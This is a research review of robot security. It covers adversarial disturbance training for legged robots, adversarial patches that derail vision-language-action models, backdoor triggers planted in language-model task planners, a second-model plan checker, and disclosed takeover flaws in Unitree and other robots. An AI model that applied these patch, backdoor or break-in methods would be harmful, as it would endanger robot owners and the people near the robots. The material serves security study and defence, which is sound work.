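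Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They disturbed a simulated Unitree G1's sensor readings, joint commands and motor strength, setting the same limits for random disturbances and a learned attacker.

| Disturbances during training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
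|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A developer who tested only with random disturbances would see 94.4 and 97.4 percent and might well consider the last two policies equally good.

When Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised the maximum random push from 30 to 100 newtons in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, training collapsed because the untrained robot could not cope. Raising the force gradually prevented the collapse, but late in training the random pushes were too easy and often came from harmless directions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) offers a compromise for TOCABI, a full-sized humanoid. In each training episode, a new network with random weights turns the robot's current state into disturbing torques at its joints. These disturbances respond to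 the robot's movements but are not designed to make it fall.

### Training the robot and its adversary in turns

Adversarial training uses a learned adversary to produce the difficult examples. In Pinto and colleagues' version of 2017, the robot's network and the adversary's both start with random weights, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy against it for a number of rounds.
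2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to reduce the robot's reward.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's pattern of disturbances. Pinto and colleagues describe the limit on the adversary's force as a way to choose how bad a case the policy prepares for, because more force produces rarer and worse situations. Too much force makes learning unstable.

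The researchers tested the method on five simple simulated figures and trained 50 policies for each task. Even with no adversary present, the best adversarially trained policies scored about 7 percent higher than the best ordinary ones on a running figure and 8 percent higher on a two-legged walker. Scores on the other three tasks were about the same. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the researchers changed the figures' mass or the friction, although training had used only one value of each.

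The adversary's tactics made physical sense. When a cart balancing a pole was already moving, the adversary pushed it further in the same direction. A push the other way would have slowed the cart and helped keep the pole upright.

### Bounding the cost of a push

On a realistic robot, training in turns can go badly wrong. Long and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons and no further constraint. The resulting policy failed immediately on stairs, slopes and uneven blocks, even under random forces. They solved the problem with an idea from control theory called H-infinity control, which limits how much error a disturbance can cause in proportion to its size. The condition is

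average cost per step < η × average intensity of the push per step

The cost is the highest possible task reward minus the reward the robot actually received, so it measures how far the robot deviates from its task. η is the maximum average cost allowed per unit of average force. If η were 0.01 per newton and pushes averaged 30 newtons, the average cost could be at most 0.3 points a step.

The adversary's reward is the cost minus η times the intensity of its push. A large force therefore increases this reward only if it does a lot of damage, so the adversary learns to look for the most damaging direction and moment. The robot's policy maximises its usual reward plus λ times the margin by which it meets the condition. When the policy violates the condition, the algorithm raises λ, which gives stability more weight in the next update.

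Requiring the condition at every step would be too strict, because a robot that has just been hit needs time to recover. Long and colleagues therefore let the cost briefly exceed the limit if the robot is moving into a state with lower expected future cost. They prove that a policy meeting this looser condition in every state it visits also meets the original one on average. Over a long run, the changes in expected future cost cancel except for the difference between the starting and final values. That difference is bounded, so its average per step approaches zero as the run gets longer.

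The proof assumes that costs are bounded and that the robot's behaviour settles into a stable long-term pattern. Training enforces the condition only on average over sampled states, so it does not show that a finished network satisfies the theorem. The calculation also covers only one adversary, not every possible push. The algorithm keeps adjusting η towards the observed ratio of cost to force, so the designer does not set it in advance as a safety limit. The formula limits only average cost, so a rare fall is still possible.

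Long and colleagues froze four trained policies and trained a new adversary against each. The three policies trained without the full method failed at the first attack, while the fourth withstood many attacks on all three terrains. The new adversaries trained for 500 rounds, a tenth as many as the policies, and used the same adversary-training procedure as the successful policy's own training. A longer or different search might have found stronger attacks.

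Videos on the project page show Long and colleagues' real robots standing on their hind legs while 3 and 5 kg balls hit them, and walking on stairs while an adult pulls on a leg. This shows that the policies work outside the simulator, but the videos don't include failure rates, and nobody was searching for the worst possible pull.

### Two repaired controllers, two outcomes

Shi and colleagues retrained both of their ANYmal policies against the learned attacks. When they attacked the policies again, the robot fell with the simple policy but not with the advanced one.

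For the simple policy, they had deliberately let the first adversary push from one side only. After retraining, they let a new adversary push from either side, and it made the robot fall mainly with pushes from the side that retraining had not covered. In a similar experiment, they ran two rounds of attack and retraining. The first round left the robot weak against pushes to the right, and the second made it more resistant to pushes in both directions.

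To train the advanced policy, the researchers replaced random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 percent of the time, and this adversary could combine commands, orientation errors and forces. New adversaries failed to make the robot fall at any tested level of orientation error, from 0.1 to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The physical robot also withstood extra disturbances from its operator. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard, while the robot running the original policy quickly lost its balance there.

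The difference probably has more to do with what the policies' retraining covered than with how advanced they were. The simple policy faced a disturbance that its retraining had left out, while the advanced one faced a larger version of what it had practised. The advanced policy's result is still encouraging, because 5 degrees is well above the 3 that had toppled it before. But nobody in the study attacked its 208 terrain heights, which Shi and colleagues consider likely to be vulnerable too. Similarly, repaired Go programs beat the attackers they had trained against and then lost to new ones.

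### When training makes a robot too cautious

A robot trained under attack at every step may learn to move too cautiously all the time, so Shi and colleagues used the adversary in only 5 percent of cases. Their repaired policy followed its commanded speed almost as well as before. The average error rose by no more than 0.008 metres per second on any terrain, and joint torques hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained under constant attack did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with random disturbances. They therefore penalized the adversary for every step on which it attacked, so that it would reserve its attacks for moments when the robot was vulnerable. The adversary then rarely attacked on flat ground, but did so when the robot was about to climb a staircase. If the penalty was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the policy to learn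 anything from the attacks.

They then tested the policy on a physical G1, with 20 runs each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. It succeeded in 90 of the 100 runs, compared with 64 for a policy trained with random disturbances. The largest gain was on stairs, from 9 successes to 17. The gain on grass was only three runs, which could be chance. Nobody attacked the robot in these tests, so they show that adversarial training helps on difficult ground but don't measure how well the physical robot resists an attacker.

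The best level of caution depends on the conditions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares an ordinary policy with five that maximise the average of their worst outcomes. For the most cautious one, these are the worst 5 percent. When the robot's speed estimate drifted or its joint commands arrived late, this policy earned almost twice as much reward as the ordinary one. But neither policy was best in all eight test settings, so the proposed system chooses between policies while the robot is operating.

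A robot could also estimate the disturbance and respond only when there is one, as *PACE* (2026) proposes. *ADAPT* (2026) calculates the outside forces on a Unitree G1 from a physical model and passes the result to the policy. This improved the robot's balance, including under uneven hand loads that were not in its training. But the estimate lags behind sudden pushes, and how the system handles them can still make the policy somewhat cautious. An adversary that changes its push quickly could exploit the delay.

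### Choosing the limits, and attacks that fail

Someone must choose which disturbances the adversary may use, and the policy may stay weak against any they leave out, as the unprotected side of the simple ANYmal policy showed. Shi and colleagues based their limits on experience with robots in the field. Those limits are sensible for accidents, but an attacker who controls a sensor is not limited to the errors it normally produces.

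A weakness found in simulation may also be absent from the real robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that simulated failures often do not transfer. Its method corrects the simulator's predictions with a limited number of tests on the target system, and found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. ANYmal's orientation errors matched closely in simulation and on hardware, which is good evidence that this attack transfers, but not that every weakness an adversary finds in a simulator will.

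A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), small changes in joint torque made a simulated four-legged robot fall but not a simulated humanoid, even though four legs are usually more stable than two. The humanoid may have been more robust, or the search may have missed the torque changes that would make it fall.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the controller from the Subterranean Challenge would have looked safe if they had tried only a reversed reward, or only one kind of disturbance at a time. Their successful attacks showed that, with the allowed commands, the original controller could not reliably tolerate orientation errors of 3 degrees. Attacks with errors of 5 degrees failed against the repaired controller, but this does not prove that it can withstand all errors of that size.

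## Images, instructions and training data that redirect a robot

Robots that handle objects usually act on camera images and a verbal instruction, which give an attacker more ways to interfere than a walking robot's joint readings do. A sheet of paper on the table can make the robot misread the scene, and an unusual word in an instruction can trigger behaviour that someone planted during training.

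### How an image becomes a movement

Security researchers often test attacks on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that anyone can download. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe its four stages. A vision encoder turns the camera image into lists of numbers, each describing part of the picture. A projector converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into a movement:

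action = action head( language model( projector( encoder( image ) ), instruction ) )

The action usually consists of seven numbers: three move the hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper.

To put a bowl on a plate, the model has to connect the word "bowl" with the right part of the image. It does this partly through attention, a calculation of how much each word should draw on each part of the image. An adversarial patch can disturb that connection. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) mapped the attention for words such as "bowl" and "book" in simulated tasks in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Adding a patch moved the peak of attention from the right object to the background or to an area next to the patch. They treat these maps as a sign of the error, not as proof of its cause.

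A robot can usually correct a single wrong movement after taking another picture, but if the patch is still in view, it can mislead the robot again from its new position, and errors can build up. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the arm's direction typically changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first step after the patch appeared. An arm that moves one centimetre per step and stays 45 degrees off course for ten steps ends up 7 centimetres to the side of its intended path, enough to miss a cup. Robots often ran out of time on long tasks as errors built up. Short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt because the robot could correct small errors before the task ended. False orientation readings do similar damage to walking robots, where one wrong correction leads to the next.

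### What the attackers knew and what they achieved

Four patch studies from November 2025 to November 2026 used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as moving bowls and opening drawers. They differ mainly in what the attacker knows. Lu and colleagues designed a patch on one model and tried it on others. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker partial access to the target model but only the start of the task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with full access to the model and one with access only to its outputs. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed patches on one model and tested them on it and four others.

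| Study | Attacker's access | Aim | Simulated success, without and with the patch | Tests on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Full access to one model, none to the targets | Failure | 98% and 6% (close relative); 92% and 86% (unrelated model) | Three tasks, repeated three times, all failed |
| Wang and colleagues | Partial access to the target, first 30 images | Failure | About 76% and 19% | Two tasks, 50 trials each with and without the patch |
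| Han and colleagues | Full access to the target, or outputs only | A chosen action | 76% and 0% (full access); 76% and 14% (outputs only) | One task, with the patch shown and removed repeatedly |
| Liu and colleagues | Full access to one model, none to four targets | Failure with a chosen object | 93–99% and 24–50% | Printed patches disrupted tasks |

Wang and colleagues report only failures under attack, so the 76 percent in their row comes from Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues, who both give it as OpenVLA's success rate.

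Attack success rates can mislead because they often count every failed run, including those that would have failed without the attack. OpenVLA fails in 23.5 percent of LIBERO runs with no patch, and it failed in 39.5 percent when Han and colleagues put an ordinary picture where the patch would go. Liu and colleagues found that a random pattern lowered the average success of five models by between 7 and 33 percentage points. Failures can therefore be attributed to an attack's design only if the attack does much more damage than an ordinary distraction. The patches in the table mostly did, except the one that Lu and colleagues tried on an unrelated model.

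### One patch on several models

A patch that works on many models is more dangerous, because an attacker can design it on a free model and use it against a robot whose software is secret. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a patch designed on OpenVLA worked well against related models. It almost completely disabled one version of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster model built on OpenVLA, and cut average success from 97 to 44 percent on four other versions, each trained on one group of tasks. But π0, an early Physical Intelligence model with a different design and different training data, still succeeded 86 percent of the time.

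Lu and colleagues explain transfer with an inequality. Suppose the patch changes the first model's internal description of the image by some amount. If a fixed linear formula roughly converts that description into the second model's, then

change in the second model ≥ σ × change in the first model − ε

Here σ measures how strongly changes carry over in the least favourable direction, and ε covers whatever the formula leaves unexplained. If the first model's description changes by 10, σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, the second model's description must change by at least 3. If σ is 0.1 instead, the bound is below zero and does not guarantee any change. When the researchers compared their starting model with a target, one linear formula explained about 65 percent of the variation in the target's descriptions. The inequality concerns internal descriptions, so even a large change does not guarantee that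 the robot fails its task.

A year later, Liu and colleagues used patches to cut π0's success rate from 93 percent to about 25 percent. They had designed the patches on FastWAM, a "world action model", which uses predictions of how the scene will change to help choose its actions. Their result was stronger partly because they placed the patches directly under an object that the robot had to move, whereas Lu and colleagues had kept theirs clear of the objects. In the new position, a random pattern alone lowered π0's success rate to 76 percent, and a patch made by Lu and colleagues' method but designed on FastWAM lowered it to 49 percent. The model used to design the patches and their position therefore account for much of the difference between the two studies, and Liu and colleagues' design method accounts for roughly the last 25 points.

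### Choosing what goes wrong

Most patches only make the robot fail, but Liu and colleagues also tried to choose which object it would fail with. In six tasks that each required the robot to move two objects, they moved the patch from under the first object to under the second without changing the printed pattern. Across five models and two patches, the robot succeeded in 17 of 600 attempts. In 89 percent of the failures, it had handled the first object correctly. The order of work may explain part of this, since accumulated errors also tend to appear late in a task.

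Han and colleagues designed a patch to make a robot perform a chosen action, such as holding still. The patch produced that action in 82 percent of steps when they had full access to OpenVLA, and in 67 percent when they had access only to its outputs. Without a patch, the robot's actions matched the target in 25 percent of steps. The attacker's control was considerable but incomplete, even where every task failed. An arm that freezes may do little harm, but the researchers also made a real arm move forward when it should not have.

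### Patches from a short glimpse, and patches that look ordinary

Wang and colleagues designed patches using only the first images from tasks that could last between 220 and 520 steps, so an attacker would not need to record a whole task. The simulated robot failed in 81 percent of runs when the patch was designed from 30 images, and in 59 percent when it was designed from ten. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Because someone would still have to print the patch and put it in place, the most likely target is a robot that repeats the same job, which the attacker could watch once and interfere with in a later round. The attacker would also need some access to the model's internal calculations, which watching the robot does not provide.

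Most adversarial patches look like coloured noise, and a person working nearby might remove one. Han and colleagues started from a harmless picture and used an image-generating model to keep it looking natural as they altered it. On six measures of image quality, their patches scored closer to an unaltered scene than earlier patches did, but the researchers did not ask people whether they would notice them. Larger patches caused more failures. When the attacker had full access to the model, a patch covering 2 percent of the image made OpenVLA fail in 77 percent of runs on one group of tasks, and a patch covering 5 percent made it fail in 99 percent.

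The version that used only the model's outputs is more worrying because it needs no knowledge of the network. It made OpenVLA fail in 86 percent of runs and π0-FAST, a relative of π0, in all of them. But at the default setting, designing one patch took 204,800 queries. In each query, the attacker submits altered images and reads the movement that the model proposes. This requires a copy of the model or an open software connection to it, so an attacker can't do it just by standing next to the robot. A company that limits or monitors such queries would make the attack harder.

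### Results on real arms

Only Wang and colleagues report enough physical trials to estimate the size of the effect. They printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it on a rigid support facing the overhead camera. The robot arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. Its success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The upper 95 percent confidence limits for the success rates with the patch are about 24 and 19 percent, still far below the rates without it.

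The drops of 60 and 50 points were measured against a scene without a patch rather than one with an ordinary printed sheet, so some of the loss may come from putting any unfamiliar object in view. Distraction alone is unlikely to explain drops this large, because random patterns caused much smaller ones in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

Han and colleagues demonstrated the patch on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they showed it the patch, continued when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is convincing evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but one task is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

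In the main comparisons by Lu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, "physical" patches were designed on a model trained with real-world recordings and then tested in simulation, not on a physical robot. They were usually weaker than patches designed on simulated data. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the "physical" patch reduced the success rate of the model most closely related to OpenVLA to 40 percent, while the patch designed on simulated data reduced it to 6 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because real scenes are more cluttered and because smoothing of a real arm's movements partly makes up for bad commands.

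### Defences against patches

Filtering images before they reach the model is easy, but the tested filters hardly helped. Wang and colleagues compressed the images in one test and blurred them in another, and the failure rate fell only from 81 percent to 79 and 80 percent. Han and colleagues also tried adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Even under their strongest compression, OpenVLA failed in 90 percent of runs. These attackers had not prepared for the filters. An attacker who knew about them could design the patch to survive them, and the filters would then probably do no better.

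A second camera may make an attack harder, because a patch that works from one angle may not work from another. But it did not stop the patches that Liu and colleagues tested on robots with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They had designed the patches for both views, allowing for perspective and for objects that hide part of the pattern. This is the only one of these protections that researchers tested against an attacker who planned for it. However, the second camera was part of the robot's normal equipment, and no program compared the two pictures. Such a comparison might catch someone tampering with one camera's signal, but it would be less useful against a printed patch, which is a real object that both cameras record correctly.

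Keeping the work area clear may help more. When Liu and colleagues moved their patches from under the object to other places on the table, the robots succeeded in 50 to 91 percent of runs, up from 24 to 50 percent. The researchers did not redesign the patches for the new places, so these figures do not show how well a clear work area would protect against an attacker who knew about it. A 25-centimetre square under a bowl is also easy to spot, at least in a factory where people know what belongs on the table. In a shop or a home, a patch that looked like a place mat with an unusual design would attract less attention.

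### Backdoors planted during training

Instructions have already made robots controlled by language models break their rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) that safeguards designed for language models overlook the physical risks. An attacker can activate a backdoor with a trigger that looks harmless, without giving an openly harmful instruction.

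A backdoor's trigger can take many forms. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a backdoor in a system that uses a vision-language model to guide a real robot arm. When told to put rubbish in a bin, the robot tried to put the bin in the rubbish. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the paths of other cars as the trigger for a backdoor in a self-driving policy.

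In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University planted backdoors in task planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. They assume a common arrangement in which many robots share one large model on a server. Each robot has a "soft prompt", a short block of numbers that goes in front of every request and adapts the model to a setting such as a kitchen. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the shared model unchanged.

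The attacker must either supply the training examples for the soft prompt or control the computers that train it, but needs no access to the robot or the shared model. Patel (2026) reports in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers such an attack realistic because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

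In most experiments, about a tenth of the training examples contained a trigger word and a harmful plan. Training then rewarded two things at once, which one can write as

total error = error on normal requests + error in producing the harmful plan when the trigger is present

Making this sum small produces a planner that works normally until the trigger appears. All seven language models tested produced the complete harmful plan between 97.3 and 100 percent of the time with a trigger, and behaved safely at least 99.4 percent of the time without one.

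Ordinary acceptance tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers ran plans from five of the models, with and without the backdoor, for six household tasks in a simulator. Average success was slightly higher with the backdoor for all five models, although success rose on some tasks and fell on others.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into a request. Someone who can do that could often ask for something harmful directly, so the backdoor matters most where a program checks requests first. A list of forbidden requests would not catch "serve apple" followed by a nonsense word. In the physical demonstration, those words led an arm on a wheeled base to pick up a toy knife and make a cutting motion on a toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows that the real robot can carry out such plans, but it includes only one harmful and one normal run, too few to measure how often the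 attack works. The percentages all come from tests in text and simulation.

### Checking the training data

Al Nahian and colleagues leave the formal study of defences to later work. They designed the attack to be hard for existing detectors to find. Many detectors look for a single trigger with an unusually strong effect, and spreading the backdoor over many triggers weakens that signal. They trained planners with up to 20 triggers, and even the least reliable trigger worked about 98 percent of the time.

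A simpler check for the customer may be to read a random sample of the training examples. If a tenth of them are poisoned, a person who reads 30 has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one, and a kitchen plan that ends with cutting a hand is hard to miss. An attacker who knew about the check could poison fewer examples or choose a subtler harm, such as throwing away a set of keys. The check is impossible if the supplier delivers only the finished soft prompt, because a person cannot read a plan from its numbers. The customer can avoid this problem by keeping the examples and doing the training in-house. Because the shared model is clean in this attack, a company that suspects a backdoor can discard the soft prompt and train a new one on data it trusts.

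Testers could also add random words to requests. In a planner with ten triggers, other words set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5 percent of cases. At that rate, trying 118 random words would give a 95 percent chance of setting off the plan at least once, if the words act independently. Nobody has yet tested either check against this attack.

### A second model that checks the plan

Several of the same researchers proposed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), that does not depend on finding the trigger. A separate language model judges the plan before the robot carries it out. A plan can be harmful even if each step is harmless alone. For example, putting medicine into a box and then throwing away the box destroys the medicine. PROTEA therefore ignores objects that the plan does not involve, goes through the steps one at a time and records what has happened to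 each remaining object. If the judge considers a step harmful, the robot stops.

The researchers tested the method on household plans, some of which they had made harmful by inserting steps. They also tried giving the judge the whole plan at once, with no filtering or record. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

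| Judge model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method caught no more harm overall and raised many more false alarms. Judging each step separately led them to flag harmless actions, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it stopped 43 of every 100 harmless plans when it judged them step by step, compared with 7 when it judged them whole. Few owners would keep using a check that stopped so many harmless plans.

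PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4. When these judges read whole plans, they caught 51 to 79 percent of the harmful plans and did worst when many harmless steps separated the harmful steps. PROTEA substantially improved their recall by removing irrelevant objects and tracking the rest. All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might do better with either method.

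Every judge did worst on the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. Throwing something away is a normal household action, so the judge has to recognize that the particular object matters. Even the best judge in the table missed about one in twenty harmful plans.

These figures also come from tests without an attacker who knew of the judge. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves, and nobody optimised a plan to get past PROTEA. The method also assumes that the judge is trustworthy, but a model from the supplier of a poisoned planner could be poisoned too. It also needs an accurate list of the objects around the robot and their condition. A real robot would usually have to build this list from its cameras, so a patch that makes it mistake one object for another would make the list wrong. If the patch only disrupts the arm's movements, the written plan contains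 nothing harmful for the judge to detect.

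## Taking over the robot's computer and network

Someone who gets into a robot's computer can take over the robot without relying on the policy to make a mistake, as an attack with an adversarial patch or a badly timed push must. Security researchers have repeatedly taken over commercial robots by getting into their computers, mostly through faults that have little to do with machine learning, such as missing logins and shared keys.

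### The parts around the policy

The policy is one of many programs on the robot's computer. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found in *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025) that a supervising program on the Unitree G1 humanoid runs 26 others, which handle movement, estimates of the body's position, speech, video and updates.

These programs exchange data through middleware. For example, one program publishes joint readings on a named channel, and every program subscribed to it receives them. ROS 2 sends such messages using a standard called DDS. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists the dangers of insecure middleware: an attacker can listen to the sensors, inject false messages, change settings, block a service or impersonate a trusted program.

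Other parts connect the robot to the outside. A new robot needs the name and password of its owner's Wi-Fi network, which a phone usually sends over Bluetooth. The robot therefore has to accept data from a nearby device before it has any network connection. Through a cloud account linked to its owner, the robot may also send status reports and receive remote commands. The update service can replace the robot's software, including the policy.

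The chain ends at the computer that drives the motors. On the G1 this is the Locomotion PC, which also controls the camera and the speaker. Anyone with full rights on it effectively controls the whole robot, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

### Why a robust policy does not help

An intruder can falsify the policy's inputs, overwrite the joint targets it sends to the motors, or replace the policy itself.

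The repaired ANYmal policy tolerated orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, but an attacker who can write the orientation message can introduce an error of 90 degrees. The attacker can also bypass the policy by sending false joint targets, which the motor controller follows just as it follows real ones. The controller's torque cap may protect the motor, but the robot can still fall.

Often an attacker needs none of this, because the robot already accepts commands to walk forwards or turn. The policy's ability to handle stairs and shoves also helps the robot carry out an attacker's commands.

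ROS 2 has an optional security system, SROS 2, that checks who sent a message and prevents others from reading or changing it in transit. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that this protection begins only when data enter the messaging system. If an attacker has already made a sensor produce a false reading, SROS 2 will securely deliver that reading. Robots therefore need both secure messages and policies that tolerate bad readings.

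### Break-ins on Unitree robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's robots that gave an attacker within range full control. It affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Unitree derives the firmware of all its models from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, so the same mistake affected all four models. The Bluetooth link also used the same encryption key on every robot.

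Makris and Finisterre audited the rest of the G1 with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics. The robot sent a status report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. During a ten-minute recording, these reports contained battery, joint and software data. The researchers also saw microphone and camera streams inside the robot, but could not confirm that these left it. At about 4.6 kilobytes each, the reports average only 0.12 kilobits a second, while the researchers measured roughly 1,000 kilobits a second on the main connection. Unless that was a brief peak, the reports account for almost none of the traffic.

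The team then ran an AI agent on the G1's computer to look for ways into Unitree's cloud. The agent mapped the connections and prepared attacks. The cloud rejected an anonymous login, and the researchers chose not to try the robot's own credentials, so the experiment did not demonstrate a break-in. Despite these findings, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they had observed in commercial robotics.

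Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng worked on a Go2 for seven days, and Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes a flaw in its middleware. The robot did not check who had sent a certain kind of message, so anyone on the same network could store a program on it. The program ran with full rights once somebody pressed a particular button on the controller, and it survived a restart. The official record, GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), covers firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 of the EDU model. It lists other versions as unaffected but does not describe a fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classed the known exploitation as proof of concept.

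Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). On 27 August 2026 he published two ways to take over the EDU model, one through the robot's network and one from Bluetooth range. He reproduced the flaws on four robots. The Bluetooth attack combined several faults. One was in Unitree's cloud, which would release a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classes the attack as complex to carry out but rates its severity 7.7 out of 10.

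Unitree added the ownership check in July, so an attacker now needs the account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The firmware fix took longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not identify a fixed version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), this version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

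Laflamme warned that an intruder could replace the AI models on the robot, tamper with its movement software or switch off collision detection. These attacks follow fairly directly from having full rights on the Locomotion PC, but changing a walking policy so that the robot still walks would take more work than breaking in.

### A robot that locks out its operator

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) reports that one flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in. From there they could watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger the emergency stop. A second flaw let an attacker with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. A third let someone on the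 local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

The three flaws affect version 5.5.0 of the controller app. INCIBE does not say how many robots were tested. It reported no fix and no known exploitation.

Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described similar problems in version 0.27.2. The robot accepted commands without checking who sent them, and ran ROS 2 without authentication by default. The app contained Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials. That advisory reported no solution either.

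### Possible and observed spread

IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Makris and Finisterre called the flaw they disclosed in 2025 "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that any real spread would depend on how owners configure and patch their robots. In 2026 Laflamme showed one G1 attacking another in a test with both robots in the same room. The July cloud fix stops that exact demonstration. None of the reports on these flaws describes an infection passing between robots outside a test.

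How far an infection could spread depends on how many others each infected robot takes over, on average:

R = vulnerable robots that come within range × chance of success against each

The infection grows if R, the average number of robots that each infected robot infects, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each infected robot comes within Bluetooth range of ten others, four of them are unpatched, and half the attacks on those four succeed. R is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the owners patch three of the four, R falls to 0.5. A G1 alone in a laboratory cannot infect anything by Bluetooth, however serious its flaw. The greatest danger is in warehouses, campuses and shows that keep many identical robots close together.

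An attack through the maker's servers doesn't need robots to be near each other. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such route, which Alias Robotics and others found in a lawnmower. Makris found another in Yarbo's mowers, which SlashGear covered in *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. The engineer Sammy Azdoufal came across a third in DJI's vacuum cleaners, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Modern Robotics describes a fourth in Shark's vacuum cleaners.

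| Robot | Weakness | Machines potentially within reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | Same server credentials on every mower | 267 connected at the time | None reported |
| Yarbo mower | Same administrator password on every mower | All active mowers | Some app flaws fixed, firmware not |
| DJI Romo vacuum | Server did not limit access properly | About 6,700 | Updates, with some concerns remaining |
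| Shark vacuum | One vacuum's certificate could command others | About 674,000 gave a relevant reply in 24 hours | Fixed on the server in July 2026 |

The figures in the third column are not counts of hacked robots. The Shark researcher, for instance, bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to take control of the other. He only observed the rest of the machines on the network.

### What a count of flaws leaves out

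On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reports the database's first figures, based on data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79 percent) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware.

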